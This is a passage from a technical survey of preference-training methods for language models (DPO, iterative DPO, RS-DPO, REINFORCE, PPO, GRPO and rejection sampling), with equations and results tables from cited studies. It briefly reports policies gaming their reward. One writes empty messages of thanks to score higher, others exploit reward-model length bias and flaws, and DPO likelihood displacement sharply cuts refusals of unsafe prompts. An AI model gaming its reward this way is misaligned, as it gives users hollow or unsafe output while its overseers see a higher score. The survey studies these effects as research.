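When they instead renewed the sampler every 32 steps, the reward jumped to 0.34, and the policy wrote friendly, empty messages of thanks. Adding a small KL penalty brought the reward back down to −0.86, still the best of the sensible results, but this version needed a reference model and about 30 hours of training instead of 4 to 6.

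### DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective and its exact solution, $\pi^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

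Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Dropping the constant and replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training leaves what Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

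The DPO loss is the usual reward model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

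Training steps go against the gradient, so each pair pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a strength set by the weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose log-probability gap has since moved 20 nats in favor of the chosen response has a weight of 0.12, and one whose gap has moved 20 nats in favor of the rejected response has a weight of 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model produce degenerate text.

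"Wrong" here is relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response a million times more likely than the chosen one, and training reduces this ratio to a thousand. The weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33, even though the rejected response is still far more likely under the policy.

### Repeating DPO on fresh pairs

DPO in its original form runs once, on a fixed collection of pairs. Iterative DPO repeats it:

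1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model, or ask a language model which it prefers.
3. Pair the best response with the worst.
4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Use the new policy as the next sampler and, optionally, as the next reference model.

Replacing the reference model with the current model sets every implicit reward back to zero, so all pairs start the next round at a weight of 0.5. The penalty then measures only how far the model has moved since the last round, whereas with a fixed reference model it measures the distance from the starting model throughout the run. As with statistical rejection sampling, three rounds solved exactly at a given $\beta$ allow as much total movement as one round at $\beta/3$.

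In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran two rounds of this kind on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following. They first trained an instruction-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 human preference pairs. This model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. For the second round, they went back to the instruction-tuned weights and trained on the old and new pairs together.

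They also applied this recipe to their own loss, pairwise CRINGE, which handles the rejected response one token at a time. At each position $t$, it samples an alternative token from the model's five most likely predictions, leaving out the rejected token itself. With $s_t^{*}$ as the model's raw output score for the alternative and $s_t^{-}$ as its score for the rejected token, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)=-\sum_t\log\frac{\exp(s_t^{*})}{\exp(s_t^{*})+\exp(s_t^{-})}.$$

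This steers the lost probability towards a token that the model already considers plausible. Simply pushing a token down gives no control over which other tokens gain. A gate then weights the whole pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-M}{\tau}\right)\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)\Big],\qquad M=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The gate closes as the chosen response becomes much more likely than the rejected one. The constants $b$ and $\tau$ set where and how sharply it closes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike DPO's weight, the gate uses the policy's own probabilities, so the method needs no reference model. A language model judged the results against answers from OpenAI's Davinci-003:

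| Method | Win rate after round 1 | Win rate after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE (labels each response good or bad) | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

An existing PPO model scored 48.5% on the same test. The second round improved all three methods, but it added 20,000 prompts as well as fresh responses. Separating the two effects would require a control run in which the original model responded to the new prompts.

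The sampler can also change after every batch. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy, asked a larger language model which was better, and took a DPO step on the resulting preference. They showed the larger model each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because such models can favour whichever response comes first. Using a language model as the annotator avoids fitting a reward model to comparisons of old responses, although the annotator may still misjudge new ones. Semi-online schedules update the sampler every few batches.

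The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. On Reddit summaries, the performance of ordinary DPO, trained on the fixed human comparisons, peaked and then fell sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters then compared the best checkpoint from each method on this task and on the two halves of the HH set.

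| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Quality out of 5, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

These margins are large, but part of the difference may come from a more consistent annotator rather than fresher data, since humans labelled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones.

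### RS-DPO: choosing pairs by reward gap

Best-against-worst pairing takes one pair from every prompt, even if all the responses are about equally good, and at most one pair from prompts that could supply several. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, instead sampled 16 responses per prompt from the instruction-tuned model, checked all 120 possible pairs, and kept those with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right)>\eta.$$

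At $\tau=1$, a threshold of $\eta=0.85$ requires a gap of at least 1.73 points. A threshold of 0.80 requires 1.39 points, and 0.90 requires 2.20. The method then runs DPO once on the pairs that meet the threshold.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 10,300 prompts from the helpfulness half of the HH set or 12,193 from WebGPT, a collection of long-form questions. The reward model was a Pythia-6.9B trained on several preference collections. GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and compared answers to 300 AlpacaEval questions with those from text-davinci-003. The AlpacaEval win rates have standard errors of 2.3 to 2.8 points.

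| Method | HH prompts: MT-Bench | HH prompts: AlpacaEval | WebGPT prompts: MT-Bench | WebGPT prompts: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.23 | 71.0% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% | 5.11 | 69.8% |
| DPO, original human pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | – | – |
| RS-DPO, $\eta=0.90$ | 5.44 | 73.8% | 5.35 | 71.9% |
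| RS-DPO, $\eta=0.85$ | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.35 | 74.9% |
| RS-DPO, $\eta=0.80$ | 5.36 | 79.7% | 5.20 | 67.6% |

On HH prompts, RS-DPO at a threshold of 0.85 scores 14 points higher than rejection sampling on AlpacaEval, far more than sampling error can explain. On WebGPT prompts it scores only 4 points higher, about one standard error of the difference. Rejection sampling's failure on HH therefore needs an explanation specific to that run, and Khaki and colleagues suggest overfitting to the single best response. PPO ran for only 150 to 200 steps, with quantised weights to save memory, so its scores are weak evidence of what a well-tuned run could reach.

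RS-DPO kept its advantage when Khaki and colleagues cut the data to one pair per prompt on average, so having more pairs doesn't alone explain it. The choice of rejected response also matters. With HH prompts, pairing the best response with a random one gave an MT-Bench score of only 5.07, below the 5.12 the model scored before this training, because the random response is sometimes a good answer.

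Win-rate differences of about two points between neighbouring thresholds may be noise. The selection rule depends only on $\tau\log\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)$, so $\eta=0.85$ with $\tau=0.8$ is almost the same rule as $\eta=0.80$ with $\tau=1$. When Khaki and colleagues ran both on HH prompts, the rules selected 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, and the resulting policies won 77.3% and 79.7% on AlpacaEval.

Khaki and colleagues also say that RS-DPO is robust to a weaker reward model. When a reward model trained only on WebGPT replaced the broader one, RS-DPO at 0.85 lost 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, rejection sampling lost 2.8 and PPO lost 4.7. This is some evidence that RS-DPO is more robust than PPO, but not that it is more robust than rejection sampling.

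### Do rejected responses and fresh samples matter?

Tajwar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a negative gradient, meaning a loss that lowers the probability of some responses, from the effect of on-policy sampling. They built tasks in which the true reward depended only on length, so that they could measure it exactly. In one task shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on preferred responses there, and PPO learned faster the more often it drew fresh samples. In another task the best length was the average length in the data, about 203. All the methods did about equally well on that task, and fresh samples made little difference.

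Their explanation uses the two directions of KL divergence that BOND combines. Fitting a fixed set of good responses spreads the policy over all of them, whereas a negative gradient quickly concentrates probability on a few of them. On-policy sampling has a similar effect, even with a likelihood loss. Repeated rejection sampling therefore gets part of the benefit without explicitly lowering the probability of any response.

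Combining on-policy sampling with learning from rejected responses also worked well. Sampling from the current policy, ranking the responses with a reward model and training on them with DPO beat both PPO and on-policy fine-tuning whenever the optimum was far from the reference model. In a test on real preference data, Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from stronger models, and DPO again raised the gold reward much more than fine-tuning on the preferred responses did. The evidence is convincing for small models that have to change a lot. By the same reasoning, the gain should be small when the policy already writes good responses often.

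*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution. Many pipelines fine-tune on one model's answers and then use feedback from a stronger model. The paper attributes nearly all the benefit of the feedback step to this mismatch, since plain fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers could do as well or better. A developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model's answers to fine-tune on.

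He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, challenge the need for pairs more directly. Their method has a language model score responses instead of comparing them, and uses the scores to weight ordinary fine-tuning on fresh samples. Weighted fine-tuning usually gives a poor response a small weight rather than training the model to make it less likely. They report better results than online AI feedback and online RLHF on MT-Bench and in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements. They also found that the scores agreed with human judgement more often than the pairwise preferences did, so the gain could come from better feedback. The result still shows that a method can compete with online DPO without using rejected responses as explicit negatives.

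### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 5, the loss is the same as if they lose 5 and 15. Both responses often become less likely, as they did when Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm pairs. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen response became more likely, which they attribute to the larger model and to pairs whose responses differed more in meaning.

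A DPO step can make the chosen response less likely, because responses share parameters in a neural network and changing one changes others. This would not happen if the policy were a table with a separate entry for every response. Suppose a policy answers a harmful request with refusal A 40% of the time, refusal B 40% of the time, and harmful instructions 20% of the time, and a training pair marks A as preferred to B. Since the network represents the two refusals almost identically, the update acts mainly on the small difference between them. It might lower B's log-score by 1, leave A's unchanged, and raise that of the harmful instructions by 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are 37% for A, 13% for B, and 50% for the harmful instructions. The DPO loss has improved, but the policy now gives harmful instructions half the time.

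*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents real cases of this effect, which it calls likelihood displacement. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals to others reduced its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the effect to pairs in which the two responses have similar internal representations, and filtering out the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented it. This is a particular concern for iterative DPO on harmlessness prompts, because a policy that already refuses most of the time will often produce two refusals. RS-DPO's threshold may not remove these pairs, since two similar refusals can still receive different scores.

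Another remedy is to add a likelihood term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

This increases the loss when the chosen response loses probability. RRHF and pairwise CRINGE already contain such a term. But likelihood training also tends to raise the probability of the rejected response, so too large an $\alpha$ brings back the weakness of rejection sampling.

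### Longer responses and pairs that grow alike

Preference labels tend to favour longer responses, and repeated training can compound the effect. If a reward model scores longer responses higher, the best response will often be longer than the worst, and the next round samples from a policy that has learned to write longer responses. The DPO loss may add to this because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats adds 20 nats to a 200-token response but only 5 to a 50-token one. RRHF averages over tokens, which removes that advantage from its ranking term but doesn't remove the bias in the labels. Guo and colleagues addressed the label bias by instructing the annotating model to prefer shorter responses. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the policy still beat the instruction-tuned model it started from.

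Pairs also carry less information as a policy's responses become more alike. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of four responses differ by 2.06 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would be expected to agree with the label 89% of the time at that gap. Three perfect rounds of best-of-4 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45, the gap to about 0.9 points, and the expected agreement to 72%. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the training scores fell from 0.66 to 0.56 over three rounds, even though the data always included the same two HH responses. As the responses become more similar in wording, the two halves of the DPO gradient also begin to cancel.

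Sampling more responses or raising the temperature restores some contrast. Requiring a minimum reward gap removes the least informative pairs, but it can also remove most of the prompts. With the weaker reward model and a threshold of 0.90, RS-DPO kept 3,449 pairs from 12,193 WebGPT prompts, so at least 71.7% of the prompts were not used in training.

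## Methods that update after every batch

Policy-gradient methods use shorter rounds, each with one batch of responses and one or a few gradient steps. A run has hundreds or thousands of these rounds, so the responses always come from a nearly current policy.

### REINFORCE

The aim is to raise the policy's expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. When the policy's parameters $\theta$ change, the reward of a given response stays the same and only its probability changes. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

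$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, estimates that average in a repeated cycle.

1. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response and subtract a baseline $b$. The result, $A=r-b$, is the response's advantage.
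3. Take a gradient step along the average of $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. Discard the responses and sample again from the updated policy.

The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, provided it doesn't depend on the response it applies to. The probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0$. The baseline reduces noise. If four responses score 10, 11, 11 and 12, training on the raw scores increases the probability of all four with almost equal weight, and the useful signal is a small difference between large updates. With a baseline of 11, the weights are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting an average over responses to the same prompt also removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry reward model can add to each prompt's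 scores.

A common baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this method, which is called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. In the example, the response that scores 12 has a baseline of 10.67 and an advantage of 1.33. Including each response's own score in the average would shrink all four advantages by a quarter without changing their relative sizes.

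### PPO: several steps on the same batch

Generating text is expensive, so it is tempting to take more than one gradient step on each batch. After the first step, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

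It then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

On the first step every ratio is 1, so PPO is an ordinary policy gradient. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes, so later steps can correct it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually take one to four gradient steps per batch before sampling again.

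PPO's baseline comes from a value model, an extra network that predicts the remaining reward at each token. Suppose a response receives a reward of 0.73, and the value model predicted 0.45 at the first token and 0.71 near the end. The advantages at those tokens are then 0.28 and 0.02, so most of the credit goes to the early part of the response. The usual implementation also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing the advantages. The drawback of PPO's baseline is that it requires training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, while the policy keeps changing.

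### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The update uses PPO's ratio and clipping, and any KL penalty goes directly into the loss. Many runs on mathematics and code leave the penalty out.

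When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. If one response out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38 and the one wrong response gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

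### Rejection sampling as a policy gradient

*DeepSeekMath* places rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one framework, as direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. The gradient of the rejection sampling loss has the same form as step 3 of REINFORCE, with a weight of 1 on the responses that rejection sampling keeps and 0 on the rest. The table shows the weights for a prompt where two of eight responses are correct.

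| Method | Weight on a correct response | Weight on a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, keeping all correct responses | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline | 1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and 0, group average as baseline | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

On fresh samples, the negative weights matter less than they appear to in the table. Rejection sampling with a correctness check is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Adding a baseline gives wrong responses negative weights but doesn't change the expected gradient. A single step on only the correct responses therefore moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as a step that also makes the wrong ones less likely, though with more noise. This holds only for the first step on a set of responses, because after that the policy is no longer the one that generated them,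 and a round of rejection sampling may take hundreds of steps.

The remaining differences are therefore whether wrong responses get negative weights and how often the sampler is updated. Tasks with checkable answers are useful for studying these differences because a program can compare each answer with the known one, which avoids reward model error.

### One round, three rounds and 300 renewals

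*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO on a synthetic counting task. Each problem consists of a range of integers, a series of filters and transformations, and a final operation. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even numbers, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower median, which is 652. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

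Chaudhry built three sets of training prompts according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. The easy set has 100 prompts with at least six correct attempts. The mixed set has 100 easy, medium and hard prompts. The curated set has the 73 prompts from the mixed set with one to seven correct attempts, which are the ones GRPO could learn from.

For rejection sampling, the untrained model wrote 192 responses per prompt, and the policy trained on all the distinct correct ones. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs on each prompt set and kept the best. GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of eight prompts per step, with one untuned recipe from earlier work. Each combination of method and prompt set ran with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always writes its most likely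 next token.

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO beat one-round rejection sampling by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1. Using three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing from the latest policy, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points, or about 30%.

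Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the one-round policies scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO on curated prompts scored 52.7%. The training data may explain part of this difference. Rejection sampling kept every correct response, so most of its data came from prompts the model already solved. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses came from hard prompts. GRPO sampled eight responses each time it drew a prompt, and gave a correct response a large weight when few of the eight were correct.

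Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones, while GRPO scored about the same on both. This contradicted Chaudhry's prediction, made before training, that choosing the right prompts would give rejection sampling most of GRPO's advantage. GRPO was already filtering its prompts during training. On the mixed set, the share of groups with eight equal rewards rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to more than 60% in the last 25.

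Two single-seed controls used the GRPO recipe on the mixed prompts with different rewards. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for merely stating a final answer gave 63.7%, so the improvement depends on rewarding correctness.

GRPO's lead over one-round rejection sampling looks solid for this task, and differences in budget are unlikely to explain it. On the curated prompts, GRPO used 19,200 responses and rejection sampling had 14,016 available. On the easy and mixed prompts, both had 19,200, and GRPO still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points, though Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results. Rejection sampling also took more optimiser steps on the curated prompts, 1,664 compared with 300 for GRPO. GRPO's responses reached the length limit more often, and truncated responses counted as wrong. Even if every truncated rejection sampling response were counted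 as correct and every truncated GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points.

The 30% figure is much less certain. Chaudhry also added the three-round runs after seeing the test results, though before generating any samples for them. These runs reused the one-round settings without a separate search, and took more optimiser steps (1,963) on more kept responses. The 3.2-point gain has an interval of 0.2 to 6.2, and evaluating the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. In a further evaluation with twice the length limit, GRPO led one round by 15.0 points and three rounds by 11.9, so three rounds would have recovered about 21% of the gap.

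The remaining 70% does not measure the value of negative weights either, because GRPO also updated its sampler 300 times, used a learning rate five times as high and generated more responses. These results come from one synthetic task, one small model and at most 100 training prompts.

### Rejection sampling with a constantly renewed sampler

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller gap when rejection sampling also drew fresh responses throughout training. In each iteration, the current policy wrote four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems from a collection of about 860,000. Fewer than five iterations produce as many responses as Chaudhry's entire GRPO run.

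They tested ordinary RAFT and RAFT++, which adds PPO's ratio and clipping but still trains only on the highest-reward responses, and they tuned every method. The table shows accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
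| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 84% on LLaMA, and RAFT++ achieved 99% on Qwen and 95% on LLaMA. For comparison, three rounds of rejection sampling in Chaudhry's experiment achieved 27% of GRPO's improvement over the untrained model.

Part of that contrast comes from how the two papers measure accuracy. Chaudhry also reports sampled accuracy, which is closer to Xiong and colleagues' measure. It rose from 42.5% to 58.5% after three rounds of rejection sampling and to 76.3% with GRPO on the same prompts, so by this measure rejection sampling achieved nearly half of GRPO's gain. But the control that rewarded any stated answer reached 60.3%, which suggests that much of the improvement in sampled accuracy can come from better formatting. Formatting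 probably can't explain all of Xiong and colleagues' result, since RAFT also came close to GRPO on LLaMA, which had already been instruction-tuned.

The number of renewals and the supply of prompts are the more likely reasons. Chaudhry makes the same point and doesn't claim to contradict the earlier result. A direct test would renew the rejection sampler at every step, which no run in that experiment did.

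**Early speed and falling entropy.** In the learning curves, RAFT++ initially improved faster than GRPO, slowed noticeably at around iteration 100, and then fell behind. Its entropy dropped much faster than GRPO's over the same period. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so it rarely finds a new way to solve a problem it currently fails.

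Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples help keep the policy exploring. As evidence, they cite an experiment on LLaMA that raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each iteration. Entropy stabilised, and RAFT++ did better late in training. This result supports the link between entropy and the slowdown, but the experiment used no negative samples.

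Another difference between the methods could produce the same pattern. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, but RAFT++ trains on all four, so its responses to that prompt lose variety without becoming more accurate. When Xiong and colleagues removed these prompts and those where every response was wrong from REINFORCE's training, entropy behaved better, but they didn't try this with RAFT++.

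**Which negative samples hurt.** Plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models, so negative weights alone are not an improvement. In the LLaMA ablations, the largest gain came from removing prompts where every response was wrong. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, training on such a prompt lowers the probability of every sampled response without showing the policy a correct one. When all-correct prompts were removed as well, the method matched GRPO, at 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA. Dividing by the standard deviation added little.

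Xiong and colleagues infer from this that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it implicitly discards prompts whose responses are all wrong. One of their own runs fits this poorly. Subtracting the group average also gives every response to such a prompt a weight of zero, but when they made only this change to REINFORCE, the model drifted further from the starting policy and earned no more reward. Discarding those prompts clearly helped in their setting, but it can't be the complete explanation.

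### How fresh the samples have to be

One can isolate the effect of renewal by keeping the loss fixed and changing only the sampling schedule. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this with DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, though some runs renewed the reference model along with the sampler. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, pairing a random correct response with a random wrong one and skipping prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

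| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| DPO, sampler never renewed | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO, renewed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO, renewed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, renewed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO, renewed every step | 58.1% | 38.8% |

Never renewing the sampler lowered scores by roughly five points on Math500 and three on NuminaMath. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500 and about half a point on NuminaMath. For this task, renewing the sampler every 100 steps worked as well as renewing it every step, and DPO did as well as GRPO. Training on every correct-wrong pair in a group instead of one random pair made no substantial difference.

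GRPO needs more adjustment to work with old samples. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) ran 4,096 updates with either 1,024 sampling phases, which is close to standard practice, or only four. With four phases, the accuracy of plain GRPO fell by 4.0 to 9.1 points on all five models tested. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.3% to 41.8%.

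The clipping was partly responsible, because as the policy moved away from the one that wrote the responses, more tokens fell outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 and stopped contributing. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, but the run later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Repeated updates had made some tokens in these responses more than 10,000 times less likely than when they were sampled. Ignoring just those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but ignoring the text after them did. The policy would almost never write the opening of such a response anymore, but training was still changing how it would continue.

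Their fix drops the entire response if it has a negative advantage and contains such a token. With this rule and the wider clipping range, training with four sampling phases reached 48.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. A single phase, with no renewal, reached 45.7%. Tian and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its average on the test benchmarks, which inflates all these scores, especially those of unstable runs.

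Negative weights make fresh samples more important. Training can raise the probability of a good response only until it reaches one, but the log probability of a bad response has no lower limit, so repeated updates on the same text can keep reducing it. When new responses are sampled from the updated model, the ones that training has already suppressed rarely appear, and the updates stop lowering their probability. Rejection sampling avoids this failure because it never lowers a response's probability directly, which makes it better suited to long rounds.

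### From checkable answers to preference scores

Unlike these, preference rewards are graded and can be wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained the same model on 1,000 prompts from real users, with scores from Athene-RM-8B, an openly available reward model. GPT-4o then judged the results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
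| None | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| DPO, sampler never renewed | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, renewed every 10 steps | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, renewed every 5 steps | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| DPO, renewed every step | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, renewed every step | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Fresh samples again helped a great deal, and far more on AlpacaEval than in mathematics, but the required frequency was different. Renewing the sampler every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts, an epoch takes 32 steps, so 100 steps would mean about three passes over the same responses. On Arena-Hard, renewing every 10 steps was clearly worse than renewing every step. An interval that works for one task and dataset can't be assumed to work for another.

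The reward also caused problems that a correctness check would not. Athene-RM-8B tends to favour long responses, and with renewed sampling the responses grew longer during training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. Online DPO on these prompts nearly doubled the scores on open-ended requests but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

GRPO's normalisation raises a further problem with graded scores. Four responses scoring 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01 receive the same advantages (−1, −1, 1 and 1) as four scoring 0, 0, 5 and 5. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the first group's update mostly reflects noise, yet it is weighted as heavily as the second's. Reward model scores also rarely tie exactly, which removes most of the automatic filtering that matters so much in mathematics. A negative advantage no longer means that a response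 is wrong, because a good response can receive one in a group of slightly better ones.

The comparisons in mathematics therefore suggest that preference training on data sampled once from the starting policy will probably improve the model less than it could, and that negative weights on old responses can destabilise a run. They give little evidence about whether GRPO would still beat rejection sampling in human judgements. A method that raises the reward faster is better when the reward is correct, but when the reward is flawed, the model also starts exploiting the flaws sooner, as Yuan and colleagues found when they updated RRHF's sampler more often.

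## The reward model across rounds

Researchers need a substitute measure of true response quality that is practical to use thousands of times. They need it to test how far they can optimize a policy against a flawed reward model before quality falls, and whether retraining the reward model lets them optimize further.

### Overoptimisation under a gold reward model

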